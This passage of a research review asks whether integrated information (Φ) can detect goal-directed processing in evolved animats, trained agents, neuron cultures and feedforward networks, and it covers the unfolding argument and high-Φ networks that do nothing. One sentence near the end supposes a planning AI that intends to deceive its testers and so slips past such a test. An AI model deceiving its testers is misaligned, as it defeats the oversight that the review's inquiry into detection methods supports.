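That helps the search, but it is little evidence that integrated information can diagnose goal-directed processing. Rewarding genome length also helped in both tasks, and it was among the most effective measures in block-catching. A long genome gives evolution more material to work with, but it isn't evidence that an animat has a goal. Rewarding the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between any two units, helped as well.

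Schossau and colleagues also selected agents for each measure alone, without rewarding performance. In the sequence task, selecting for Φ improved performance only very slightly, and selecting for the other measures did not improve it substantially. The researchers point out that a network can integrate information without acting on it.

### Performance, memory and goals

Fitness in all these experiments measures results, and an animat can get good results by following a fixed rule. Edlund and colleagues traced the wiring of their most successful animat, which reached 88% of the best possible fitness. One unit stored the beacon's signal. At the next wall, the animat went right if the beacon had been on and left if it had not, and it reversed when it hit a side wall. This is much like the walker with the memorised route, with one bit of memory added, and no part of the circuit computed what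 a move would lead to.

Edlund and colleagues describe a unit in another of their animats as holding an expectation. By default, the unit was set as if the next beacon would point left, and a beacon pointing right changed it. Even this expectation was about a signal, not the consequences of an action, and the animat reached only 74%.

The experiments partly separate memory from performance. The comparisons at equal fitness and the disabled sensor both suggest that Φ follows the amount of information an animat must hold internally. But the experiments don't separate memory from goal-directed processing, because nobody classified the animats by whether they chose actions for their expected outcomes. The evolutionary trends therefore can't show whether Φ tracks goal-directed processing. Albantakis compares equally successful animats in *A Tale of Two Animats*.

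Researchers could use two tasks to test whether Φ rises with memory or with the evaluation of outcomes. In a copying task, the animat would repeat a signal it saw three steps earlier, which requires memory but no evaluation of outcomes. In a comparison task, it would see everything relevant at once and have to compare where several moves lead. If Φ rose in the copying task but not in the comparison task, it would be tracking memory.

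Even the link with memory depends on units being scarce. A chain of three units, each copying the one before, stores the last three readings without any loop, so its causal Φ is zero. An animat with four hidden units can't use many of them for such a chain, but a larger network could. The minimum found in evolved animats may therefore result from their very small brains, and gives little reason to expect a similar minimum in networks with thousands of spare units.

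## Does integrated information rise when networks are trained?

In experiments so far, training does not reliably raise integrated information. The strongest positive claim is that early values of Φ_R help predict how much reward an agent will eventually earn, but this does not show whether the values rise with training. In a direct comparison, trained agents had about half as much integrated information as an untrained baseline. In other experiments, it rose early in learning and then fell.

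Most of the animats evolved their own wiring. A trained network usually starts with all its connections in place, and training only changes their weights, so a high score may come from loops that existed before training.

### Predicting reward from early scores

Pigozzi and Levin trained agents on six tasks, from keeping a pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which the agent gathers resources and fends off enemies. Half the agents had feedforward networks, and the other half also had a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which adds loops. They used two training algorithms for each task and ran every combination with ten random seeds, each of which gives the network different starting weights, for a total of 240 runs of a million steps each. They measured Φ_R, which they call causal emergence, in the 64 units that feed the choice of action.

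They expected a link with learning because, in earlier simulations of gene regulatory networks, Φ_R had increased after the networks learned an association. For trained agents they have a different hypothesis, which is that Φ_R in successful agents changes in a direction associated with higher reward.

To test this, they described the course of Φ_R over time with a handful of numbers, such as its spread, its slope and its number of peaks, and compressed these into two coordinates. An agent's history then becomes a path across a plane. A linear model that predicts reward from position on the plane gives the direction in which reward increases fastest, and the alignment score compares this with the overall direction of the path:

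alignment = w · (e_end − e_start) / (|w| × |e_end − e_start|)

Here w is the direction of increasing reward, and e_start and e_end are the start and end of the path. A score of 1 means the path led straight towards higher reward, and −1 means it led straight away.

| Task | Alignment with reward |
|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 1.00 |
| Two-legged walker, 2D | 0.86 |
| Two-legged walker, 3D | 0.35 |
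| Four-legged walker, 3D | 0.49 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

When Pigozzi and Levin averaged the alignment of the path's individual steps instead, every score was between 0 and 0.03, so any link with reward appears only over the long run. They suggest Crafter's negative score may come from the time agents spend exploring early on.

These scores do not show that Φ_R rose, because none of the numbers that describe the path is the average level of Φ_R. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* nevertheless describes the result as growth with training. If Φ_R swings widely at first and settles down as the agent learns, its spread falls while reward rises, so the path leads towards higher reward and the alignment is close to 1. This can happen whether the average Φ_R rises, falls or stays the same.

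High scores are also less surprising than they look. The formula's numerator is the change in reward that the fitted model predicts between the start and end of the path, so if reward rises during training, almost any measurement that changes along with it will score above zero. Pigozzi and Levin subtracted a straight-line time trend from both the coordinates and the reward to guard against this. But agents often improve quickly and then level off, and subtracting a straight line doesn't remove that curve. Also, about a third of random directions on a plane have an alignment above 0.86 or below −0.86.

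The scores beat those of random projections but did not differ significantly from those of standard descriptions of a network's activity, such as its entropy or how strongly it correlates with its own past.

The prediction result is more informative. Pigozzi and Levin used a random forest, which averages the guesses of many decision trees, to predict each run's final reward from data from the first fifth of the run. Φ_R predicted it better than any single standard measure in all six tasks. Together, the standard measures predicted it better than Φ_R in four tasks, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding Φ_R to the standard measures improved the predictions in three tasks and didn't worsen them in the other three.

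So Φ_R carried some information about the outcome that the standard measures lacked, at least in half the tasks. But Pigozzi and Levin left out an obvious predictor, early reward. An agent that already earns a lot after a fifth of its training will probably finish well. Each task's 40 runs also mixed two algorithms and two kinds of network. If the forest was trained on all 40 together, a measure could have predicted reward merely by indicating which algorithm had trained the agent.

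### Trained agents against untrained ones

The agents in *Perspective Latents* received no reward and learned mainly by predicting their next observation. They moved around a grid 15 squares wide and 9 high. Their observations were noisiest on the left and clearest on the right, so they came to prefer moving right.

Each agent had a fast layer of 16 units, which encoded its current surroundings, and a slow layer of 12 recurrent units, which accumulated history. The policy, which picks actions, took input from both. But the study's author, Hongju Pae, kept the policy's training signals from reaching the slow layer, so only the prediction task and a penalty for abrupt changes shaped that layer.

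Nearly all the Φ_R was in the slow layer, which averaged 1.42 after training, compared with 0.011 for the fast one. Pae notes that the design makes this partly predictable, since the slow layer has loops and the fast one doesn't. The result is still awkward for treating Φ_R as a sign of goals, because nothing in the slow layer's training rewarded it for informing the agent's choices, although it could do so.

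Pae compared these agents with an untrained baseline:

| Average in the slow layer | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_R | 2.98 | 1.42 |
| Decoupling | −0.51 | +0.12 |
| Downward causation | 3.41 | 1.22 |
| Contributions that start from the parts | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Training reduced total integrated information and changed the balance of its components. Downward causation shrank by almost two thirds, which accounts for most of the fall. Decoupling, the link from joint state to joint state, went from negative to positive.

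Pae argues that the mix shows what the agents learned, while the total mostly reflects the architecture. As further evidence, Pae reversed the noise levels partway through some episodes, so that the clear side of the grid became the noisy one. In trained agents, decoupling hardly changed and downward causation fell by 0.23. In untrained agents, both changed much more.

This reading depends on the redundancy rule, the least reliable part of the method. The rule can assign the wrong amounts to decoupling and downward causation even when their total is right, as it does for the swapping pair. The shift from −0.51 to +0.12 may therefore partly reflect how the rule divides up the information. The change of 0.04 in trained agents' decoupling is a third of its average value, so it doesn't show that decoupling is stable.

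The effective sample is also smaller than the 300 per group used in the significance tests. Pae recorded ten episodes from each of 30 trained and 30 untrained agents and treated every episode as an independent sample. But an agent's ten episodes all come from the same weights. In the worst case they would be nearly identical, and the effective sample would be 30 per group. The t-statistic, which compares a difference with its expected random error, would then shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Values above roughly 2 are usually considered significant.

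| Comparison | Size of t with 300 episodes | Worst case with 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_R, trained and untrained | 25.1 | 7.9 |
| Downward causation, trained and untrained | 21.2 | 6.7 |
| Decoupling, trained and untrained | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Downward causation in trained agents, before and after the noise reversal | 6.6 | 2.1 |

The fall in Φ_R easily survives this correction. The change in decoupling probably does too, since its average was positive in 22 of the 30 trained agents but only 9 of the 30 untrained ones. The effect of the noise reversal on trained agents becomes borderline.

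Shuffling the order of the time steps cut the trained agents' Φ_R by 99.4%, from 1.42 to 0.009, so the score didn't come only from how often each level of activity occurred. But shuffling would also destroy the predictability of a signal that merely drifts slowly, so the result doesn't show that the slow layer was integrated in any interesting sense. Pae plans comparisons with equally smooth signals.

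A bigger problem is that the trained and untrained agents probably received different observations. Trained agents tended to move right, towards clearer observations, and there is no reason to expect this of an agent with random weights. Input alone can shift the score considerably. After the noise reversal, the scores for the three groups of components in untrained agents changed by +0.51, −1.36 and −0.05, a net fall of about 0.9 without any learning. The recording after the reversal was also shorter, which may explain some of the difference. Feeding the same recorded observations to trained and untrained networks would separate the effect of learning from the effect of input.

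The two studies' findings are compatible. A steady fall in Φ_R from 2.98 to 1.42 could produce an alignment score near 1 if reward rose at the same time. The studies also looked at different parts of the agent. Reward shaped the layer that Pigozzi and Levin measured, while Pae kept the policy's training signals away from the slow layer. Pigozzi and Levin could probably settle whether Φ_R rose in their agents by reporting its average at the first and last checkpoints. Their episode count implies 21 checkpoints per run, which fits one before training and 20 during it.

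### Predicting the walls and avoiding them

An agent can learn to predict its surroundings without achieving what its designers want. Langer and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with two internal units, 1,000 with three and 1,000 with four. Each agent drove for 50,000 steps, and the researchers analysed the last 25,000.

The link between better prediction and higher Φ depended on the version of Φ. In agents with four units, the information-geometric measure Φ_T had a strong negative rank correlation with free energy, so agents that predicted better tended to have higher Φ_T. The Φ of IIT 3.0 had a similar but weaker correlation. Langer and colleagues also compared the causal measures with how surprising each observation was. These correlations were between 0 and −0.3 for IIT 3.0, between 0 and −0.2 for the Φ of IIT 4.0, and about 0 for φ_s.

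Multi-information, which here measures all dependence among an agent's observations, actions and internal units, was also strongly correlated with free energy in the four-unit agents. Good prediction may therefore be associated with dependence in general, as good navigation seemed to be in the maze experiments with animats.

How well agents predicted was only weakly related to how well they avoided the walls. The table gives the rank correlation between free energy and the share of time an agent avoided the walls. A negative value means that agents with better predictions avoided the walls more.

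| Internal units | All agents | Without agents that succeeded less than 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.06 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.07 | −0.27 |

A few agents had very low free energy but almost never avoided the walls. An agent stuck against a wall probably senses much the same thing at every step, which is easy to predict. Langer and colleagues discuss success only in relation to free energy, so their results don't show directly whether any version of Φ correlates with success. A correlation between Φ and prediction isn't enough to show this, because prediction and success are so weakly related.

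These agents are goal-directed by construction. Before each move, an agent predicts what it would observe under different sequences of actions and favours those that keep it off the walls. Since every agent chooses this way, differences in Φ among them can't show which ones pursue a goal.

### When the body does more of the work

Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, used the same kind of racetrack to study how an agent's body affects integration in its controller. They gave the agents sensors of different lengths and calculated a good policy for each length, so the agents did not learn.

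They measured the body's contribution, which they call morphological computation, as the mutual information between one sensor reading and the next, given the agent's action. The idea is that a suitable body leaves less work for the controller, much as soft fingertips let a person pick up an egg without calculating the exact pressure.

As the sensors grew longer, morphological computation rose and the controller's Φ_T fell. The agents performed best with medium-length sensors, between 1.25 and 2.25 units, so performance did not track either measure.

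Φ_T was highest in the agents with the shortest sensors, whose controllers had the least influence on their movements (almost none). A high Φ_T was therefore not a reliable sign of a purposeful controller in these agents.

Langer and Ay conclude that an agent needs less integration in its controller when its body does more. That can't be the whole explanation, because Φ_T fell in the same way with longer sensors in agents whose controller had no connection to the motors. The body can't take over work from a controller that does none, so the fall in these agents must have another cause, perhaps the change in the signals from the sensors.

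A test of goals should therefore also measure the connections into and out of the controller. Langer and Ay later did this by multiplying Φ_T by the information flow from the sensors to the controller and by the controller's influence on the actions. The product is zero whenever the controller is cut off from the sensors or the actions. However, it is still a measure of influence, and a controller that follows a memorised route can also have a lot of influence.

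### A rise followed by a fall

Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, studied agents that had to learn how their actions change what they sense. The agents had two controller units and trained for 20,000 steps. Langer and Ay counted the best third as successful. These agents avoided the walls more than 16.8% of the time, so a successful agent could still spend most of its time stuck.

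In the successful agents, Φ_T rose during the first 400 steps and then fell sharply, ending between about 0.05 and 0.15. In the unsuccessful agents, it stayed between about 0.3 and 0.38, so a high score late in training was a sign of failure. Langer and Ay argue that an agent needs integration while it is learning how its world behaves, and can rely more on its body once it knows.

They tested this by removing the connections between the two controller units, which forces Φ_T to zero. They did the same to agents that could use accurate statistics of their own experience and so didn't have to learn a model of the world.

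| Agents | Average share of time off the walls |
|---|---|
| Moving at random | 7.95% |
| Learning a model, controller units separated | 8.01% |
| Learning a model, controller units connected | 15.21% |
| Given accurate statistics, controller units separated | 33.69% |
| Given accurate statistics, controller units connected | 33.83% |

Separating the units made learning agents little better than random ones, but it hardly affected agents that didn't need to learn a model. This is better evidence than a correlation, because Langer and Ay changed the capacity for integration and measured the effect on performance. But separation also removes connections that might have helped for other reasons. Removing each unit's connection to itself instead would show whether performance depends specifically on the links between units or whether a two-unit controller does badly after losing any of its connections.

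Integration in the controller wasn't necessary for success either, since about 2.1% of the agents with separated units still counted as successful. These agents combined information about their actions and their controller's state when predicting the next observation, a step that Φ_T doesn't cover, so a test of the controller alone would have given them a score of zero.

Living neurons showed a similar rise and fall. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, researchers grew neurons on a chip and stimulated them through 32 electrodes. Two hidden on-off sources determined how likely each electrode was to fire a pulse. Over 100 sessions, the neurons' responses came to distinguish the sources. The proxy for Φ rose in the early sessions, then declined or levelled off, but on average it finished above its starting value.

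| Quantity compared with the Φ proxy | Average rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.886 | 0.810 to 0.933 |
| Accuracy | 0.378 | 0.029 to 0.645 |
| Free energy | 0.360 | 0.013 to 0.629 |

The study measures belief updating by Bayesian surprise. Accuracy here means how well those beliefs account for the stimulation, not success at a task, since the neurons had no way to act. Accuracy correlated negatively with the proxy in 7 of the 27 experiments. The experiments used only 12 cultures, so some shared the same neurons and the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

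The strong correlation between integrated information and Bayesian surprise could arise because more varied responses raise both, even if belief updating has no special connection to integration. The researchers calculated both quantities from the same recorded responses, and Bayesian surprise had a correlation of 0.777 with how varied those responses were.

The researchers offer a more specific mechanism, based on a simplified mathematical model. Suppose one pattern of activity dominates a network, and let λ, between 0 and 1, measure how strongly that pattern sustains itself. Then, roughly:

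Bayesian surprise is proportional to 1 / (1 − λ)

Φ = ½ × λ² / (1 − λ²)

If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, Bayesian surprise becomes 5 times as large and Φ becomes about 13 times as large. In the model, λ rises while connections are strengthening and falls once responses have settled, which would produce the rise and fall in both measures. The researchers did not fit the model to their recordings, so the model shows only that such a mechanism is possible.

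The positive correlation between Φ and free energy seems to contradict the results of Langer and colleagues, whose agents had higher Φ when free energy was lower. The researchers reconcile such findings by proposing that Φ first rises and then falls as free energy declines, so the sign of the correlation depends on whether a network has passed the peak. That may be right, but the proposal is hard to refute because it fits either sign. Testing it would require predicting when Φ will peak.

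If Φ rose and then fell during training, it would be very hard to use as a diagnostic, because the same value could belong to a network that has barely started learning or to one that has nearly finished. Repeated measurements during training could distinguish the two, but someone who is given a finished network usually has only one measurement.

### Networks that only classify

Work on feedforward classifiers came earlier and used measures designed for them, since their causal Φ is zero. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, measured how much one layer's units jointly determine the next layer. They set the first layer to random values, recorded the effect on the second, and calculated:

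φ_feedforward = information from the whole first layer to the whole second layer − sum of the information from each unit in the first layer to each unit in the second

If an output unit turns on only when exactly one of two inputs is on, knowing one input alone doesn't help predict the output, and the score is 1 bit. If two output units both copy the same input, the formula subtracts that bit twice and the score is −1 bit, a fault it shares with whole-minus-sum Φ.

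Marrow and colleagues found that this score grew more during training in networks that recognised handwritten digits than in networks that sorted iris flowers from four measurements. They suggest that digits require a network to combine more inputs. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of five or six units, and each task had only three runs.

The University of Göttingen's press release *Looking deep into the Network* (2023) describes another study of handwritten digits, in which researchers there used partial information decomposition to find how many units one has to read together to recover what a layer represents. The number fell during training and was lower in layers closer to the output. This suggests simpler processing, but it doesn't contradict Marrow and colleagues, because a unit can depend on many inputs jointly and still be easy to read on its own.

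A digit classifier has no actions to choose between and gives the same answer to the same image regardless of the consequences. The increase in integrated information that Marrow and colleagues measured therefore came from the demands of the task, in networks that had no goal.

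## Can goals and integrated information come apart?

A network can have either goals or integrated information without having the other. A feedforward network has a causal Φ of zero however well it plans, and some networks that do almost nothing have a high Φ. The high scores are a problem for a test based on Φ under nearly any view of what goals are. Whether the zeros are a problem is more disputed, because on one view a system without integration can't have goals of its own.

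### Why every feedforward network scores zero

The smallest feedforward network is a chain of two units. Oizumi and colleagues describe one in which a detector, D, turns on when light reaches it, and an output unit, O, copies D one step later. No connection runs from O back to D.

The method for calculating Φ tries cuts in both directions. Cutting the connection from D to O replaces D's signal with a random value, so O's two possible next states become equally likely. There is no connection from O to D, so a cut in that direction leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the loss is log₂(p/p) = log₂ 1 = 0. Φ is the loss across the cut that makes the least difference, so the chain scores zero even though O follows the light perfectly. If D copied O instead of the light, the two units would become the swapping pair and score 2 ibits, but they would no longer detect anything.

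The same reasoning covers feedforward networks of any size. Since there are no loops, one can order the units so that every connection runs from an earlier unit to a later one. In any group of two or more units, the last one sends nothing to the others, so cutting its outputs to them changes nothing and the group scores zero. A single unit also scores zero, because it has no connection to itself.

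### Agents that finish the course without integration

Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared animats that did equally well with different wiring. Each animat had at most four hidden units and had to follow a path on a grid. Symbols on the path told it when to turn left or right. Evolution rewarded every location it reached on the path, penalised steps off the path and gave a bonus for finishing early. There were three versions of the task, with 50 evolutionary runs each:

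| Turn symbols | Meaning of the symbols | Generations | Final agents that completed every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always the same | 50,000 | 50 |
| 2 | Reassigned at random for each path | 150,000 | 31 |
| 4 | Reassigned at random for each path | 150,000 | 16 |

When the meanings changed, an animat could work out which symbol meant left and remember it until the end of the path, or it could use a slower workaround. Two of the 16 successful animats in the four-symbol version had no working sensor for the turn symbols. All 97 successful animats also completed two test paths that were not used in their evolution.

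In every version, some of the successful animats had no group of hidden units that influenced one another, so their Φ under IIT 3.0 was zero. This was true of most successful animats in the simplest version. They weren't strictly feedforward, because each of the 97 had at least one hidden unit that fed back to itself. IIT 3.0 assigns no Φ to such units, as in the block-catching animats, but IIT 4.0 might assign them some. The experiment therefore shows that animats can succeed without integration between units, but it doesn't show that they can succeed without feedback loops.

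Albantakis then asked which measures depended on the task and which on the wiring. One measure is the uncertainty that remains about an animat's hidden and motor units once its last four sensor readings are known. It was close to 0 bits when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit in the other two versions. It varied very little among animats doing the same version, so it reflected what the task required. The extra bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, and animats with zero Φ held it too.

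Φ varied with the network's wiring. It differed widely among animats that had all completed the same paths, and on average it was highest in the version with two changing symbols, not the one with four. A related measure, the summed integrated information of all groups of units in the network, correlated at 0.80 with the size of the largest set of units that could all influence one another.

Another result matters more for a test of goals. Albantakis calculated what share of the direct causes of an animat's movements came from its hidden units rather than its sensors. This share varied widely within each version and did not correlate with Φ or any of the other proposed measures of autonomy. One animat had a Φ of zero but a high share. Because goal-directed processing is a way of selecting actions, a test for it should at least register whether internal units cause those actions, and Φ did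 not do so in these animats.

The animats succeed with zero Φ by following turn signals, which falls well short of choosing actions for their expected outcomes. Their success therefore doesn't show that a network can plan with zero Φ. One way to test this is to take a network that plans and remove its loops.

### Unfolding a network

A network without loops can reproduce a fixed number of steps of a network with loops if it has one layer of units for the starting states and another for each step. For three steps of the swapping pair, this takes four layers of two units. In each layer after the first, the left unit copies the right unit of the layer before, and the right unit copies the left. The last layer reaches the same state as the pair after three steps. The pair has a φ_s of 2 ibits, and the layered copy has a φ_s of zero. Copying T steps of an n-unit network this way takes n × (T +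 1) units.

Suppose the original network predicts where several moves would lead, compares the results and picks the best move. In the layered copy, the layers that predict still feed the layers that compare, and the comparison still determines the move. The copy therefore selects its action because of the expected outcome, even though its causal Φ is zero.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, used unfolding against IIT as a theory of consciousness. They argue from four premises:

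1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these rest on people's reports of their experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input–output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input–output function unless it measures what happens inside them.
4. Researchers can't treat any kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because they are still trying to find out how brain activity gives rise to it.

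"The unfolding argument: Why IIT and other causal structure theories cannot explain consciousness" concludes that integrated information theory (IIT) is either false or untestable. If a recurrent system and its feedforward equivalent give the same reports, the evidence for consciousness is the same in both, yet IIT holds that only the recurrent one is conscious. The only support for that distinction is IIT itself.

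The first three premises carry over to goals, with behaviour in place of reports. He and colleagues give an exact example of the third by comparing a recurrent network of four noisy units, with a φ of 0.28 bits, to a feedforward chain with a φ of zero. Two steps after any input, the output has exactly the same probabilities in both, so observing it at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit took about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network, and recording all four units took about four trials.

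The fourth premise of the unfolding argument doesn't apply to goals. Researchers can look for a goal inside a network by finding the layers that predict outcomes, altering a prediction and checking whether the choice changes. They can therefore test whether Φ detects goals, and the unfolding argument makes this easier by supplying pairs of networks that plan in the same way but differ in Φ.

### How far the equivalence goes

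Doerig and colleagues rely on theorems showing that feedforward networks with enough units can approximate any input–output function. They also note that researchers trained feedforward networks to play Atari games better than people, and that others later matched this with recurrent networks. But equal game scores don't show that two networks plan alike. A feedforward equivalent could even be a huge list of stored answers, which wouldn't plan at all. Only a layer-by-layer copy is sure to preserve the original's calculations.

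A feedforward copy of a recurrent network, which has no loops, has a limited memory. A unit that switches between on and off with each button press can track whether the number of presses is odd or even for as long as it runs. A feedforward copy built to cover ten steps will be wrong if the only press was eleven steps ago. *Consciousness* therefore restricts the equivalence to computations with a maximum length, and notes that the feedforward version usually needs many more units and connections.

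*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* claims that unrolling a network the size of the human brain, even for hundreds of milliseconds, may take "supra-astronomical resources". That looks too pessimistic for layer-by-layer copying, where the resources needed grow only in proportion to the time covered. If the network updates every millisecond, covering 300 milliseconds takes 301 copies, and covering a day takes about 86 million. Unrolling therefore takes fairly few resources for a planner that makes each decision afresh from what it can currently observe, but far too many for one that has to remember its whole history.

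Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, avoid both limits by letting each unit feed itself. They start with two units that both read the pair's present state. One turns on if both units are on (AND), and the other turns on if at least one is (OR). The replacement also has two units, but the first only copies itself, while the second turns on if at least one of the two is on. The states of the two networks match one to one:

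| AND/OR network, now → next | Replacement, now → next |
|---|---|
| 00 → 00 | 00 → 00 |
| 01 → 01 | 11 → 11 |
| 10 → 01 | 10 → 11 |
| 11 → 11 | 01 → 01 |

Hanson and Walker compare a network with a replacement of the same size that differs only in how its states are labeled. Each network has three states that never change and a fourth that leads to one of them. The original has a Φ above zero. The replacement can run forever, but influence between its units runs only one way, so Hanson and Walker give it a Φ of zero. They argue that Φ therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of labels and not on the computation.

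The labels are arbitrary only while nothing else is attached to the units. If the first unit drove a motor, relabelling the states would change the movements unless someone added a translator between the network and the motor. Hanson and Walker acknowledge that their examples have no input except the passage of time. Their result of zero integrated information holds under IIT 3.0. Under IIT 4.0, the unit that copies itself would score 1 ibit on its own, because cutting its connection to itself makes its two possible next states equally likely.

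Feedforward equivalents of the same size exist only for some computations. Hanson and Walker say that the pattern of transitions must have a lot of symmetry, and they know of no way to tell in advance whether it has enough. For other computations they appeal to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a result about breaking machines into simpler parts that pass signals one way. They take it to show that every system with Φ above zero has a feedforward equivalent, though perhaps a larger one.

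That claim is too strong if the parts must be on-off units. With no outside input, the first unit in such a network can only settle into staying constant or alternating, so its cycle lasts one or two steps. Each later unit either keeps the cycle the same length or doubles it, so the length of the whole network's cycle is always a power of two. A ring of three units that pass a single "on" signal around repeats every three steps, so no network of this kind can imitate it forever. The theorem avoids this limit by allowing parts with more than two states, but building a three-state part from on-off units would bring back the loops.

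### Replies to the unfolding argument

Supporters of IIT accept that feedforward equivalents exist. Albantakis and colleagues say so outright, and conclude that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) reports that the published replies instead attack the assumptions of the unfolding argument. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blog post by SelfAwarePatterns, describes one such reply, whose authors consider it fair to take a person's known internal structure into account when comparing the person with a black box. This is an objection to the fourth premise, and it is even stronger for goals, because finding out how a network selects its actions doesn't require reports of experience.

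*When philosophical nuance matters* objects that Doerig and colleagues describe a system's functions too coarsely. For goals, the objection is fair when applied to input–output functions, because a planner and a list of stored answers can have the same input–output function. But it doesn't justify using Φ as a test for goals, because the layered copy also matches the planner's internal steps.

*Time consciousness* traces the dispute to the assumption that time moves in discrete steps. That assumption may matter for brains, but an artificial network running on a digital computer does update in steps.

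*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* makes a more practical objection, that feedforward copies stop matching the original once someone interferes with them. Flipping a unit in a recurrent network can affect everything the network does afterwards, whereas flipping one in a feedforward copy affects only the calculation passing through that layer. This difference is real, but it concerns how the networks react to internal disturbance. If someone blocks a corridor in a maze, both networks receive the change as an input and find the same way round.

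In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply to critics that IIT may be a good theory of something, but not of consciousness. They argue that consciousness as IIT defines it would not affect anything measurable. A similar worry applies to any theory that requires integration for having goals. If a planner had a goal and its layered copy did not, the goal would make no difference to which action either chose.

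### Goals of one's own

Albantakis defends such a requirement in the essay *A Tale of Two Animats*, which compares two animats that play the block-catching game perfectly. One has only feedforward connections, and the other has two hidden units that influence each other. Albantakis argues that the goal an observer can ascribe to both, catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, belongs to the experimenter who designed the game.

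The argument starts from the premise that information matters to an animat only if it makes a difference to the animat's own mechanisms. Researchers can train a program to read the size of a block from an animat's internal states, but that shows only that the information is available to the researchers. The argument also requires some set of units to form a single whole, because otherwise there is no animat for the information to matter to. In the feedforward network, Albantakis finds only a cascade of switches, and any border drawn around some of them would be arbitrary. The two hidden units in the other network constrain each other, so their border doesn't depend on an observer.

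Even so, Albantakis doesn't claim that the integrated animat has goals of its own. In Albantakis's view, integration is necessary for such goals but not sufficient. The animat's core has at most three mechanisms, enough at best for distinctions such as "same" and "different". Agents with their own goals would need an enormous number of mechanisms, and Albantakis writes that it is "still a long way" from the animats to such agents, leaving open what kind of causal structure they would require.

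*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) instead treats goals as internal representations that control rational behaviour and can combine with one another and with new knowledge. A runner who wants to finish a marathon and avoid injury can combine the two into one goal, and will train differently as a result. This account doesn't require loops, so a feedforward network has a goal if it contains a state that steers its actions in this way.

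The two approaches lead to different conclusions about the layered copy of a planner. If goals are states that control behaviour, the copy has a goal, and the test misses it because the copy's Φ is zero. If a goal has to mean something to an integrated system, the copy has no goal of its own and zero is the correct result. But this second definition makes Φ part of what a goal is, so no experiment on a feedforward network could ever show that the test had missed a goal.

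A high score isn't informative on Albantakis's view either. Integration is only one requirement for having goals, so researchers would still need another way to identify which integrated systems have goals before they could test whether those systems tend to score higher.

Part of the disagreement is about the level at which to describe a system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine consciousness, separates a system's behaviour from the computation behind it, and both from the causal structure that carries out the computation. Goal-directed processing is a kind of computation, while causal Φ measures causal structure. Different structures can carry out the same computation, so Φ isn't guaranteed to reveal goal-directed processing. For someone worried about what a system might do, the computation is what matters, because a planner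 that intends to deceive its testers is no safer after it has been unrolled into a feedforward network.

### High Φ in networks that do almost nothing

A network with a high integrated information score and no goal is easy to build. One example has an even number of units, each of which turns on if an odd number of the others are on, and off otherwise. If the network starts with an even number of units on, its state never changes. If it starts with an odd number on, every unit switches at every step, so the network alternates between two states.

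Under IIT 4.0, n such units have a φ_s of n ibits. If a cut replaces even one of a unit's inputs with a random value, the unit's next state is equally likely to be on or off, because one input can turn an odd number into an even one. Each unit that loses an input therefore adds 1 ibit to the loss, and the cause side gives the same figure because every state has only one possible predecessor. The ratio is lowest when every affected unit loses all n − 1 of its inputs. Several cuts tie at this ratio, and the published rule selects the one with the largest value, which separates all the units and loses n ibits. Four units therefore have a φ_s of 4 ibits, twice that of the swapping pair, and a thousand units have 1,000, even in a state that never changes.

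In 2014, Scott Aaronson raised this kind of problem as an objection to IIT's account of consciousness. His examples included devices that only apply an error-correcting code, which protects a message by adding bits that record whether certain groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. A suitable code ties every part of the message to many others, so cutting the device anywhere loses a lot of information. A large enough device of this kind could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Aaronson was objecting to an earlier version of Φ, but the odd-and-even network shows that the objection also applies to φ_s in IIT 4.0.

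Tononi accepted the result and replied that even a large flat grid of simple gates would be conscious according to IIT, and that intuition is a poor guide to which things are conscious. According to Barrett and colleagues, supporters of IIT have since developed this idea. In a grid where each unit connects to its neighbours, any unbroken patch cannot be reduced to separate parts, while a pair of separate patches can. These patches overlap in the same ways as regions of the visual field, so IIT links grids to the experience of space.

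Whatever its merits for consciousness, this reply doesn't help a test of goals. Nobody can check whether a grid experiences space, but a grid that takes no actions can't be selecting actions for their expected outcomes. Albantakis and colleagues point out that even a system in a fixed state, which does nothing, may have a rich causal structure. A statistical Φ calculated from recordings would avoid this mistake, because activity that never changes carries no information and gives a value of zero. But statistical measures produce other false alarms, such as the high Φ_R of untrained agents.

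It is just as easy to give a high score to a device that does something useful. Doerig and colleagues show how to carry out any input–output function with a Φ of zero or with a Φ as high as one likes. A crude way to raise the score is to put a thousand of the odd-and-even units inside a thermostat's case without connecting them to the switch. The thermostat works as before, but the most integrated set of units in the box now scores 1,000 ibits. Checking that the high-scoring units affect the device's actions would detect this trick, but not one in which those units affect the actions without evaluating any outcomes.

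### Random networks near a phase transition

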